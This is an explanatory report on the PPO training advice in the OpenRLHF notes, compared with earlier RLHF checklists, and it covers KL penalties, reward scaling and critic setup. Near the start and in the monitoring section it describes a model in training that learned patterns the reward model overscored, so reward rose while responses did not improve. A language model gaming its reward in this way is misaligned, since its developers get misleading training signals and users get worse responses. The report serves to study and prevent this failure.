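# Jian Hu's notes on training language models with PPO

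## The notes, the two earlier checklists and the training loop they describe

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers usually start by training a text-predicting model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They then train a reward model on human comparisons between pairs of responses, so that it can give any finished response a single score. In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model.

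PPO is hard to run well on language models, and the failures are easy to miss. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a plain version of PPO. The training loss settled and the reward climbed, but human and GPT-4 judges saw no matching improvement in the responses, because the model had learned to produce patterns that the reward model scored too highly.

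Practitioners have therefore published lists of settings that keep training stable. One is "Advanced Tricks for Training Large Language Models with Proximal Policy Optimization", a 2024 post on the document-sharing site Notion. It collects advice for users of OpenRLHF, an open-source library for this kind of training.

*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) credits the notes to Wei Shen, Jian Hu, who leads the library, Pengyu Zhao, Xiaonan He and Lichang Chen, in that order. "Hu's notes" is still a reasonable shorthand, since the advice links to the library's code, and a later paper, also titled *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), lists Hu as the sole contributor of the library's PPO implementation.

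"Secrets of RLHF" also lists a Wei Shen as an author, but this seems to be a different person. *Welcome to Wei Shen's LLM Blog*, which uses the Notion workspace where the 2025 paper locates the notes, links to one Google Scholar profile, while the Wei Shen who studied at Fudan University and lists "Secrets of RLHF" on a CV links to another. So the two documents probably have no author in common.

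The notes have moved between Notion workspaces. The two OpenRLHF papers and the library's front page, in a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, link to three different ones. The post's code links go to at least five snapshots of the library, which suggests that the post gained items over time. The advice was still in use in fall 2026, when OpenRLHF's package page listed PPO as the default algorithm and referred users to "Notion best practices".

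### One training step

PPO training for a language model involves four models:

- The **actor** (or policy) is the language model in training.
- The **critic** (or value model) predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. It trains alongside the actor.
- The **reward model** scores finished responses and stays fixed.
- The **reference model** is a frozen copy of the actor from before reinforcement learning, usually the SFT model.

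The main engineering problem OpenRLHF addresses is holding four large models in memory. In the 2024 paper's example for a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, the actor and reference model share four GPUs, the critic and reward model share another four, and the remaining eight generate text.

A step begins with a batch of prompts. The actor generates a response to each one, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and the software records the probability the actor gave each token it chose. Generating the responses took about 80% of the training time when Hu and colleagues profiled a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward model then scores each response together with its prompt, producing a single number.

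PPO needs a reward for every token, but each response gets only one score. The standard solution is to add that score to the last token's reward, so the rewards for earlier tokens don't directly reflect how good the response was. Every token's reward, including the last one's, also includes a KL penalty for giving the token a different probability than the reference model does.

Advantages fill that gap. The advantage of a token is how much better things turned out for choosing it than the expected result at that point:

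$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and $a_t$ is the next token. $Q$ is the expected total reward after choosing that token, and $V$ is the average of $Q$ over all the tokens the actor might have chosen. The critic estimates $V$. Nobody can observe $Q$ directly, so the software estimates it from the rewards that followed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critic predicts 0.4 at a token halfway through a response, and the rewards from there to the end add up to 1.0. In the simplest estimate, the advantage is 0.6, and the update makes that token more likely. If the rewards added up to 0.1, the advantage would be −0.3 and the token would become less likely. Subtracting the critic's prediction makes the updates less noisy, because some prompts lead to high scores almost regardless of what the actor writes. Most implementations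 use Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), a formula that can give more weight to either the observed rewards or the critic's predictions.

The last part of the step is the update itself. PPO compares the probability that the actor gives a token now with the probability it gave when it wrote the response:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{then}}}$$

It then adjusts the actor to maximize the clipped objective:

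$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$ and any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. Hu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

The ratio matters because each batch of responses is used for several updates. In the test run in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), each batch held 1,024 responses and each update used 128, which makes eight updates per batch. At the first update the actor has not changed since it wrote the responses, so every ratio should be exactly 1. After that the ratios drift. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it gives even an unchanged actor slightly different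 probabilities each time and so makes the ratios wrong from the start.

For real ratios one can turn to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a post from the company behind a widely used library of language models. In one test, after two epochs of training with PyTorch's version of the Adam optimizer and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the largest ratio was 1.81. A token with that ratio and an original probability of 20% would now have a probability of about 36%. What PPO does with it depends on the sign of the advantage:

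- With an advantage of +1, the unclipped term is 1.81 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant, so making the token still more likely gains nothing and it stops influencing the update.
- With an advantage of −1, the terms are −1.81 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.81, which is the unclipped term, so the update keeps pushing the token's probability back down.

Clipping removes the incentive to go further in a direction that already looks good, but keeps the incentive to reverse a bad move. Ratios can still end up far outside the permitted range, as the 1.81 did, because all tokens share the same network weights and a single optimizer step can overshoot before clipping has any effect. In that test PPO clipped about 2% of the ratios. With the TensorFlow version of the optimizer, which OpenAI had originally used, the largest ratio was 1.23 and PPO clipped about 0.5%.

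Clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the actor changes. Clipping compares the actor with its own version from a few updates earlier, and that earlier version is reset with every batch. The actor can therefore stay inside the clip range at every update and still end up far from where it began. The KL penalty accounts for this drift because it compares the actor with the frozen reference model throughout the run.

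Training on each batch also moves the critic's predictions toward the rewards that followed. The actor then generates new responses and the cycle repeats.

### What the notes and the OpenRLHF paper recommend

In the notes, Shen, Hu and their co-authors aim for stable training and better results than Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a simpler method that learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. They sort their advice into tricks specific to language models, tricks specific to PPO, and strategies from recent papers. They describe the first two groups as effective and already present in several libraries, but caution that it remains unverified whether the newer strategies work on any particular task.

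Items in the post typically come with a sentence or two of explanation and a link to the lines of OpenRLHF code that implement them. The advice includes adding the score only at the end of the response, setting GAE to rely on observed rewards, starting the actor from the SFT model and the critic from the reward model, and giving the actor and critic different learning rates. It also includes mixing some supervised training into the PPO updates, so that the actor keeps the abilities it had after SFT, and averaging the loss over tokens instead of responses.

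The most compact statement of the library's approach is in the 2024 paper, where Hu and colleagues list eleven tricks and refer to the notes for details:

1. Take the reward model's prediction only at the token that ends the text.
2. Apply reinforcement learning token by token, not to the response as a single action.
3. Include a KL term.
4. Include a pretraining loss (ordinary next-token prediction), scaled relative to the policy loss.
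5. Normalize the rewards.
6. Normalize the advantages with statistics computed across all GPUs.
7. Raise the learning rate linearly at the start, then lower it along a cosine curve.
8. Start the critic from the reward model's weights.
9. Give the actor a lower learning rate than the critic.
10. Freeze the actor at first, so that the critic can settle.
11. Compute advantages with GAE.

The list and the notes only partly overlap. For example, item 4 is a pretraining loss in the paper, while the notes describe a supervised loss meant to preserve the SFT model's abilities, and the two losses may use different data. This report also relies on the paper for reward normalization, global advantage normalization and the initial freezing of the actor (items 5, 6 and 10).

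The paper gives each trick one line. Hu and colleagues tested the whole set together on Llama 2 7B, but ran no experiment that removed a single trick. By 2025 they had dropped the list. They now describe the training loop in an appendix and refer readers to the notes for implementation tips.

### The two earlier checklists

Two well-known checklists from 2023 preceded the notes. The three documents cover different questions, which matters when comparing them, perhaps more where they agree than where they disagree.

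Hugging Face reproduced OpenAI's original RLHF code from 2019. The tasks were small by later standards. A GPT-2-era model had to continue a passage for 24 tokens with positive sentiment or vivid physical description. The post's learning curves were nearly identical to those of OpenAI's code. Getting the original curves took some work because the old code ran only on eight V100 GPUs with 32 GB each, and part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost and had to be replaced. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) later presented the post on the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference.

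Matching a learning curve is good evidence that a checklist describes what OpenAI did, but much weaker evidence that each item helps, because a faithful copy includes the useless choices along with the useful ones. The post tests a few items directly, most thoroughly in the optimizer comparison above, but it justifies most items by their presence in OpenAI's code.

To find out which tricks matter, Zheng and colleagues varied how PPO scales and clips rewards and advantages, how it restrains the actor, and how the models are initialized. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, fine-tuned on a million instruction examples, and trained it on prompts drawn from 20,000 helpfulness queries and 8,000 harmlessness queries. Because the reward had turned out to be a poor guide, they tracked response length, the KL divergence from the SFT model (how far the actor's probabilities had moved),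 and perplexity (roughly, how uncertain the model is about the text it writes). They called their preferred combination PPO-max and evaluated it on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

This is the closest of the three to a controlled comparison, but it has limits. The researchers compared tricks using only the 7-billion-parameter model and a random subset of the data, and they stopped runs once they had seen enough to compare them. A trick that makes no visible difference in a short run could still matter in a long one. They also say they aimed more for stability than for the best final model.

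The notes, by contrast, give OpenRLHF users default settings for their configuration files, often as specific numbers. They contain little evidence of their own for these choices.

The 2023 Hugging Face post left out summarization, which OpenAI's 2019 work had included, because a run took almost four days and the training was brittle. In a March 2024 follow-up, Huang and colleagues turned to OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, in which models condense Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds each and documented more than 20 details. As judged by GPT-3.5, larger models wrote better summaries, and the two largest outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

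Some of those details are not part of PPO itself. For example, people often take the shortcut of using the same special token to end a response and to pad short ones. Software treats that token as padding and ignores it during SFT, so the model never learns to end a summary and often keeps writing.

These documents all draw on OpenAI's early RLHF work, so a setting can appear in each simply because OpenAI chose it, and their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. The groups that wrote them now also overlap. Weixun Wang co-wrote both OpenRLHF papers and the summarization follow-up. Jian Hu and Shengyi Huang, first author of the Hugging Face post, both co-wrote *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of reinforcement learning tricks for reasoning models.

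## Setting the reward: KL penalty, normalization and clipping

In the notes, Shen, Hu and their co-authors give each token this reward:

$$r_t = \mathbf{1}[t = T]\; r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $T$ is the position of the last token, so only that token receives the score. The second term applies to every token and compares the actor as it was when it wrote the response ($\pi_{\text{old}}$) with the reference model ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$). When the actor gave a token a higher probability than the reference model does, the log ratio is positive and the reward goes down.

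Huang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 continues "usually" with ", he would". With a score of 0.4 and β = 0.15, the rewards are:

| Token | Log probability, reference | Log probability, actor | Log ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | 0.050 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | 0.006 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | 0.6351 | 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305 |

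The first two tokens receive a small bonus because the actor now assigns them a lower probability than the reference model does. This is how the penalty should work, since KL divergence is a nonnegative average over everything the actor might write, and the log ratio for a single sample can be positive or negative. Over the whole response, the log ratios add up to 0.261, for a net penalty of about 0.04.

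The formula in the Hugging Face post needs a minus sign. The post calls the term a penalty but writes it as β times the log ratio, added to the score. As written, the formula rewards the actor for moving away from the reference model and gives the token "would" a reward of 0.495.

The log probabilities also need to match the way the actor generated the text. OpenAI's code divides the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature before computing the log probabilities. When Huang and colleagues left this step out in an informal test, KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

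### How large β should be

Published values of β differ by several orders of magnitude. The default in OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* is 0.01, which stays fixed unless the user sets a KL target. Its example PPO command for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also uses 0.01.

OpenAI's 2019 code starts β at 0.15 and then adjusts it to keep KL near a target:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + e\,\frac{n}{H}\right), \qquad e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right)$$

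The target KL is 6, the horizon $H$ is 10,000, and $n$ is the number of steps since the last adjustment. Suppose KL has reached 9 and $n$ is 500. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip cuts to 0.2, so β grows by a factor of 1 + 0.2 × 500/10,000 = 1.01, from 0.15 to 0.1515. Any KL above 7.2 leads to the same 1% increase. At that rate β takes about 70 adjustments to double, so the controller can only correct slow drift.

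(Huang and colleagues describe this KL as the distance from the "previous policy". The formula in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* has the reference model there, which is the distance that matters for the penalty.)

Adaptive control has since become less common. According to the same lecture, practitioners now tend to use a small fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term. TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, has removed its adaptive controller, but OpenRLHF still offers one.

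The KL penalty adds up over the response, so its total depends on the response's length as well as on β. OpenAI used β = 0.15 with 24-token responses, while OpenRLHF's example command uses β = 0.01 and allows 1,024 tokens. If the actor drifts by the same average amount $d$ per token, the total penalty for a full-length response is 0.15 × 24$d$ = 3.6$d$ in OpenAI's setup and 0.01 × 1,024$d$ ≈ 10.2$d$ in OpenRLHF's. If scores are on a similar scale, OpenRLHF's setup is therefore stricter despite its smaller β.

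Zheng and colleagues ran the most relevant experiments on the penalty. Anthropic had used a coefficient of 0.001 and seen little effect. Zheng and colleagues used 0.05 and found the penalty critical for stability, especially late in training, when runs that relied only on clipping rewards or advantages kept drifting. Response quality improved noticeably even while KL stayed close to zero. A weaker penalty gave higher rewards but moved the model further from the original. Training fluctuated at the start in every setting. Tying the importance sampling to the reference model removed those fluctuations but made the final model worse.

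They also tried other ways of restraining the actor. Varying PPO's clip range made little difference and stabilized training less than the KL penalty did. An entropy bonus, which rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied, could work about as well as the penalty, but changing one threshold by 10% made training collapse.

The evidence for using a KL penalty with a learned reward model is decent, but the evidence for any particular β is much weaker. The runs were short, and a higher reward under a weak penalty doesn't mean the responses are better.

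### What to watch during a run

Zheng and colleagues recommend monitoring KL, perplexity and response length. In their failed run with plain PPO, KL rose, responses got longer and perplexity fell, while reward and loss showed no sign of the problem. The distribution of scores kept its original shape while training was stable, then developed a long tail of unusually high scores after the collapse. They argue that the best model comes from before the collapse, which is a good reason to save checkpoints often.

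Length was a warning sign partly because their reward model overrated long answers. In the Chinese test pairs where its scores conflicted most with human annotations, it gave higher scores to noticeably longer responses, some of which contained made-up facts.

None of these measurements has a threshold. All the variants tried, including the stable ones, showed similar shifts in length and perplexity early in training. A change that continues is more worrying than an early one that levels off.

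### Putting scores on a common scale

Training a reward model on comparisons constrains only the differences between scores, so their average can be any number, and their spread varies from one reward model to the next. For example, a reward model's scores might have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and one response might have a raw score of 30. There are three common ways to rescale that score.

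OpenAI's 2019 code uses a gain and bias that stay fixed throughout reinforcement learning. To set them, it collects responses from the original pretrained model, scores them, and picks the two numbers that give those scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the example, the gain is 1/4 and the bias is −0.5, so a score of 30 becomes 7. Throughout training, a normalized score of 0 means that a response is as good as a typical one from the original model.

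The same code later whitens the per-token rewards within each minibatch, after the KL penalty has been applied. It subtracts the minibatch mean, divides by the standard deviation and adds the mean back. In an example from Huang and colleagues, nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0 keep their mean of 1.6 but now range from about 0.05 to 3.15. Adding the mean back is important when response lengths vary, because subtracting a constant from every token's reward would change a response's total by an amount that depends on its length. One drawback is that a response's reward depends on which other responses are in its minibatch.

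Running normalization uses the mean and standard deviation of the scores seen so far, usually followed by a clip:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

With $\delta = 5$, the example score becomes 7 and clipping reduces it to 5. Clipping gives a single extreme score, which may well be a reward model error, less influence on the update.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with several values of $\delta$. A tight clip of 0.3 held training steady for a while, but the monitoring measurements kept rising slowly, which suggested that a longer run would still collapse. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a clip this tight would put about three quarters of them at the limits, and the actor would learn little more than whether a response was above or below average. Looser clips let the model change more and reach higher rewards later in training,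 but the responses were not necessarily better. They advise clipping loosely and relying mainly on other constraints. They also tried dividing rewards by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum, without subtracting a mean, and this made no visible difference to the training curves.

Combining these treatments can backfire. In their runs, training converged when they normalized and clipped both rewards and advantages, but changing the advantages conflicted with clipping the critic's loss. They recommend stabilizing training at the reward level.

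In OpenRLHF, running normalization is optional, though the example PPO command turns it on, and the default clip range is −10 to 10. The guide describes both as acting on raw rewards, so their order is worth checking in the installed version. Normalizing first turns the score of 30 into 7, which the clip leaves unchanged, while clipping first reduces it to 10, which normalization then turns into 2.

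#### The order of scaling and KL

Dividing the scores changes what β means, and this is easy to overlook. If the software divides scores by 4 and then subtracts the KL penalty, the total for a response is

$$\frac{R}{4} - \beta\,\text{KL} = \frac{1}{4}\left(R - 4\beta\,\text{KL}\right)$$

so the same β has become four times as heavy relative to the score. Whitening the sum divides both parts by the same number and leaves the balance alone.

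Suppose β is 0.05 and the actor writes two responses to a prompt. Response A has a score of 6 and a KL of 40, and response B has a score of 2 and a KL of 10.

| | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | A |
| Scores divided by 4, then KL | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | B |
| KL first, then the sum divided by 4 | 1 | 0.375 | A |

PPO-max normalizes and clips the scores before subtracting the KL penalty. β is therefore measured in standard deviations of the score, so a value that works with one reward model has some chance of working with another. However, turning normalization on or off without retuning β changes the strength of the penalty. With running statistics, the strength can also change during a run. If the standard deviation falls from 4 to 2, the same β gives a penalty half as large relative to the raw score.

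### KL in the reward or in the loss

The KL penalty can also be a separate term in the loss instead of part of the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with comparisons among several responses to the same prompt, made this popular. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept KL in the reward for the basic version of their critic-free method and made it a separate loss term for the variant aimed at reasoning tasks.

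The choice involves three formulas, known as k1, k2 and k3. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, the reference model's probability divided by the actor's:

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

k1 is the log ratio from the start of this section. John Schulman described all three in 2020 as ways to estimate the size of the KL divergence from samples. The divergence in question is the reverse KL, which averages over text that the actor writes. k1 gives the right value on average but is noisy. k2 is somewhat off. k3 is also right on average, because $u$ averages to 1 over the actor's own samples and the two extra terms cancel, and it tends to be less noisy when the two models are close.

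GRPO's designers chose k3 for these properties. But training depends on the gradient, and an accurate estimate can have the wrong one. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warned that differentiating a KL estimate usually doesn't produce the gradient of the KL. The correct gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

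When k1 is in the reward, the software treats the log ratio as a fixed number, and the policy update multiplies it by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. That reproduces the formula exactly. When the software differentiates a formula as a loss, the results are different:

- k1 gives $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. The reference model has dropped out, and what remains averages to zero, so k1 as a loss adds noise and no constraint.
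- k2 gives $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which is correct.
- k3 gives $(1-u)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which is close to correct only when $u$ is near 1.

This is the argument in the REINFORCE++ appendix, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, give the full proof. (The papers share an author, Jason Klein Liu, so they aren't independent confirmation.) The coefficients show how far k3 can go wrong. A positive number pushes the probability down, toward the reference model's:

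| Actor's probability ÷ reference's | k1 in reward, or k2 as loss | k3 as loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9.00 |
| 0.72 (the comma above) | −0.33 | −0.39 |
| 1.89 ("would" above) | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The choice of KL estimator hardly matters while the actor stays close to the reference model. Once the actor makes an output much more likely than the reference model does, k3 barely strengthens the correction as the gap grows, because its coefficient can't exceed 1. If the actor makes an output much less likely than the reference model does, k3 can produce huge updates.

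The REINFORCE++ appendix describes k3 as an estimator of the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's text. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this is true of k3's gradient but not of its value. So k3 is fine for a monitoring chart, while k2 is a poor choice there because its value is wrong, even though its gradient is right.

The equivalence between k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss holds only under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action, while libraries usually work token by token. An early token can lead the actor into text where it differs a lot from the reference model. Putting KL in the reward counts the later penalties against that early token, which a token-by-token k2 loss doesn't do.

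The proof also assumes that samples come from the current policy. PPO makes several updates per batch, so after the first update the samples come from an older policy. PPO's probability ratio and clipping automatically apply to a KL term in the reward, but a KL term in a separate loss needs its own correction, which Liu and colleagues say implementations commonly leave out.

#### What the experiments found

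Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model on 7,300 problems. Using k1 as a loss gave nearly the same results as having no KL term. k2 kept the model closer to the reference than k3 did, with less variation in rewards and response lengths. But they used β = 0.5, 50 times OpenRLHF's default, and both k2 and k3 held the reward well below that of the run without KL.

Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and other institutions ran a larger comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on math problems with β from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed fully or partially at every β. Several runs with k1 as a loss were unstable. Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss, and k1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage over k3 as a loss for Qwen2.5-7B was about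 6% on math and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 16% and 4%. A higher β made results worse in both stable setups.

That study supports the original PPO arrangement but has no k2 runs, so the evidence for Hu's choice of k2 for reasoning tasks is mostly the gradient argument and the smaller experiment. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) provides some support from a different kind of language model, the diffusion model. In its experiments, using k3 as a loss caused gradient spikes, while k2 stayed steady.

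OpenRLHF's current options follow this reasoning. According to its guide, k1 is the only sensible choice in the reward, while either k2 or k3 can be used as a loss. The trainer prints a warning for other pairings. OpenRLHF's recipe for math reasoning uses k2 with a coefficient of 0.00001. With a coefficient this small, the difference between k2 and k3 probably matters only if the actor drifts very far from the reference model. Setting the coefficient to 0 removes the reference model, which saves memory.

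### Penalties for unfinished responses

Some problems are easier to handle with a direct rule than with the reward model. In OpenAI's 2019 tasks, a continuation without a period between tokens 16 and 24 received a fixed score of −1, regardless of the reward model's score. OpenRLHF has a similar option for responses that hit the length limit. A negative setting, such as −0.5, replaces the reward with that number, while a setting between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward. Multiplying is risky if rewards can be negative, because a setting of 0.5 would raise a truncated response's reward from −1 to −0.5. Another option gradually increases the penalty as responses approach the limit.

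### The supervised loss as a second constraint

The notes add a supervised loss to the PPO update. This loss can limit drift that the KL penalty misses, because the penalty only measures drift on the actor's responses to the training prompts. If those prompts are all requests for advice, the actor could get worse at translation without being penalized. A supervised loss on translation examples would directly counter this. However, it adds another coefficient to tune, and too large a value would keep the actor close to the SFT answers that reinforcement learning is meant to improve on.

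The closest test mixed pretraining text, instead of SFT examples, into the PPO updates. Zheng and colleagues evaluated their Chinese models on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. Scores fell after PPO, but they fell less when pretraining text was mixed in. This makes it plausible that the notes' version, which uses SFT data, also helps. However, SFT data is usually narrower than pretraining data and may protect fewer abilities.

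## Preparing the critic and choosing the learning rates

Rewards affect the actor only through the advantages, which also depend on the critic's predictions. Early in training, those predictions can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, the critic predicted 0.4 and the rewards added up to 1.0, so the token's advantage was 0.6. An untrained critic might predict 2.0, which would give an advantage of −1.0, and the update would make a good token less likely. Some of these errors average out over many responses, but others steadily push the actor in one direction, and it can lose abilities it had after SFT before the critic's predictions become accurate.

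### How λ determines the critic's influence

GAE starts from the one-step error, which is the reward for a token plus the change in the critic's prediction:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage is a weighted sum of these errors from the current token to the last one:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The discount factor γ is normally 1 for language models. With λ = 0, the advantage is just the first temporal-difference error, so it depends heavily on the critic's next prediction. With λ = 1, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the sum of the remaining rewards minus $V(s_t)$.

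The choice between λ = 1 and a smaller λ matters most when the critic is bad. At λ = 1, the only critic prediction left in the advantage estimate is $V(s_t)$. It doesn't depend on the token the actor picks next, so its errors cancel on average and only add noise. When λ is below 1, the estimate also includes predictions at later tokens, which vary with the actor's choice, so their errors bias the update.

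The notes recommend λ = 1, partly because it reduces the critic's bias when the reward comes from fixed rules. It is also the default in OpenRLHF.

Consider a critic that outputs zero everywhere, and a response with a score of 1 on its last token. Ignoring the KL penalty, every one-step error is zero except the last, which is 1. A token $n$ positions earlier then has an advantage of $\lambda^n$:

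| λ | 100 positions before the score | 1,000 positions before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A good critic makes up for this. If its prediction rises when a response takes a promising turn, nearby tokens get credit from that rise, not only from the final score. But the critic usually learns from targets built with the same λ. If the final reward is 1 and the critic predicts zero everywhere, λ = 0.95 makes its target 100 tokens before the end 0.006 instead of 1, so the reward signal takes many updates to spread back to early tokens.

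Setting λ = 1 increases variance, because each advantage then includes all the randomness in the rest of the response. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) write the variance as the sum of $\lambda^{2l}\,\text{Var}[\delta_{t+l}]$ plus covariance terms. If 100 one-step errors δ are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², the total is 100σ² at λ = 1 and about 10σ² at λ = 0.95.

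This noise is less of a concern for language models than for games, where λ = 0.95 became standard. Rewards accumulate during a game, so the noise can keep growing as the game gets longer. A language model's response gets only one score, so apart from the KL penalty, the noise is limited by how much scores vary.

Zheng and colleagues plotted the two extremes of λ and found that λ = 0 gave less variance than λ = 1 but was numerically less stable. They used 0.9 everywhere else, following earlier implementations.

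### Where the critic's weights come from

The notes start the critic from the reward model, which already reads a prompt and response and outputs a number on the right scale.

OpenAI's 2019 code initialized the critic more simply. Huang and colleagues document that the critic was a small output layer (a value head) on the policy itself, with its weights and bias set to zero, so every initial prediction was zero. That was a reasonable first guess, because OpenAI had normalized the scores so that a typical response from the original model got 0. The responses were also only 24 tokens long, so even at λ = 0.95, the first token would receive about 31% of the final score.

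Merging the actor and critic saves memory, but Hu and colleagues point out that the critic then can't start from the reward model. The shared network body has to start as the SFT model because it must generate text, whereas the reward model's output layer works with the reward model's own body, whose weights changed during training on comparisons. OpenRLHF keeps the actor and critic separate partly for this reason.

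Starting the critic from the reward model has a flaw, though, because a reward model learns to score finished responses and a critic has to predict the outcome from every unfinished one. Yuan and colleagues found that their reward model gave lower values to earlier tokens, where the response was less complete. The predictions therefore rose along the response even when it was not going especially well, and each rise looked like a positive one-step error.

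Suppose predictions rise by 0.01 per token and λ is 0.95. A token with 100 such steps ahead of it gets a spurious advantage of about 0.20, while a token with five gets about 0.05. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, early tokens had the most inflated advantages, responses quickly became shorter, and math scores fell. They blame the inflated advantages for the shorter responses. The rule used to check answers did not obviously favor short ones, and the collapse did not occur when they trained the critic first.

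Zheng and colleagues found that the critic's starting weights mattered much less. They started one critic from the reward model and another from the SFT model plus a random output layer. The two runs converged to similar results and differed only in numerical stability early on. However, they used PPO-max, which includes critic pretraining. If the runs kept that step, it would have removed much of the difference between the starting weights.

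The actor's starting point mattered far more in their experiments. Without SFT, its language ability deteriorated badly and training failed. They concluded that SFT is indispensable, which now looks too strong. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on math with no SFT data and got strong results. They had a newer base model and problems with checkable answers, which made training much easier than teaching a 2023 model open-ended dialogue.

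### Training the critic before the actor

The OpenRLHF paper's remedy is to freeze the actor at the start of training. The actor still generates responses and the reward model still scores them, but only the critic is updated.

OpenRLHF still offers this through the setting `--critic.freezing_steps`. Despite the name, the setting freezes the actor, as OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* warns. OpenRLHF's example PPO command leaves it unset, so anyone who copies that command should add it. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes an equivalent option, and verl, the open-source library that Yuan and colleagues used, has one too.

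A warmup step with the actor frozen still takes most of the time of a normal step, because generation continues. But the actor doesn't change during the warmup, so later runs with the same starting actor and reward can reuse the saved critic.

Zheng and colleagues pretrained the critic until its prediction loss approached zero. They found that this made training more stable and recommend it in place of learning-rate warmup. They tested this with plain PPO but ran their other initialization tests with PPO-max, so the results don't show how much pretraining adds to an otherwise well-tuned setup.

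Yuan and colleagues describe a fuller procedure. They generate responses with a fixed SFT model, train the critic on them with λ = 1, save it, and load it at the start of each PPO run. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. They interpret the fast phase as the critic learning the right range of values, and the slow phase as it learning which tokens lead to good outcomes. A short warmup might teach the critic only the range of values.

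Their comparison of pretraining lengths lends some support to this. After 100 steps of PPO, the scores on AIME, a difficult American math competition, were 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect the longest run overfitted, but the differences could also be partly noise. The best number of pretraining steps will depend on the batch size and task.

A better stopping rule is explained variance, which NVIDIA's library logs:

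$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

Here $R$ is the return the critic is trained to predict. Explained variance is 0 for a constant prediction and 1 for a perfect critic. Yuan et al. and *VAPO* both say to train until the value loss and explained variance are low, but this must be a mistake, because explained variance should be high.

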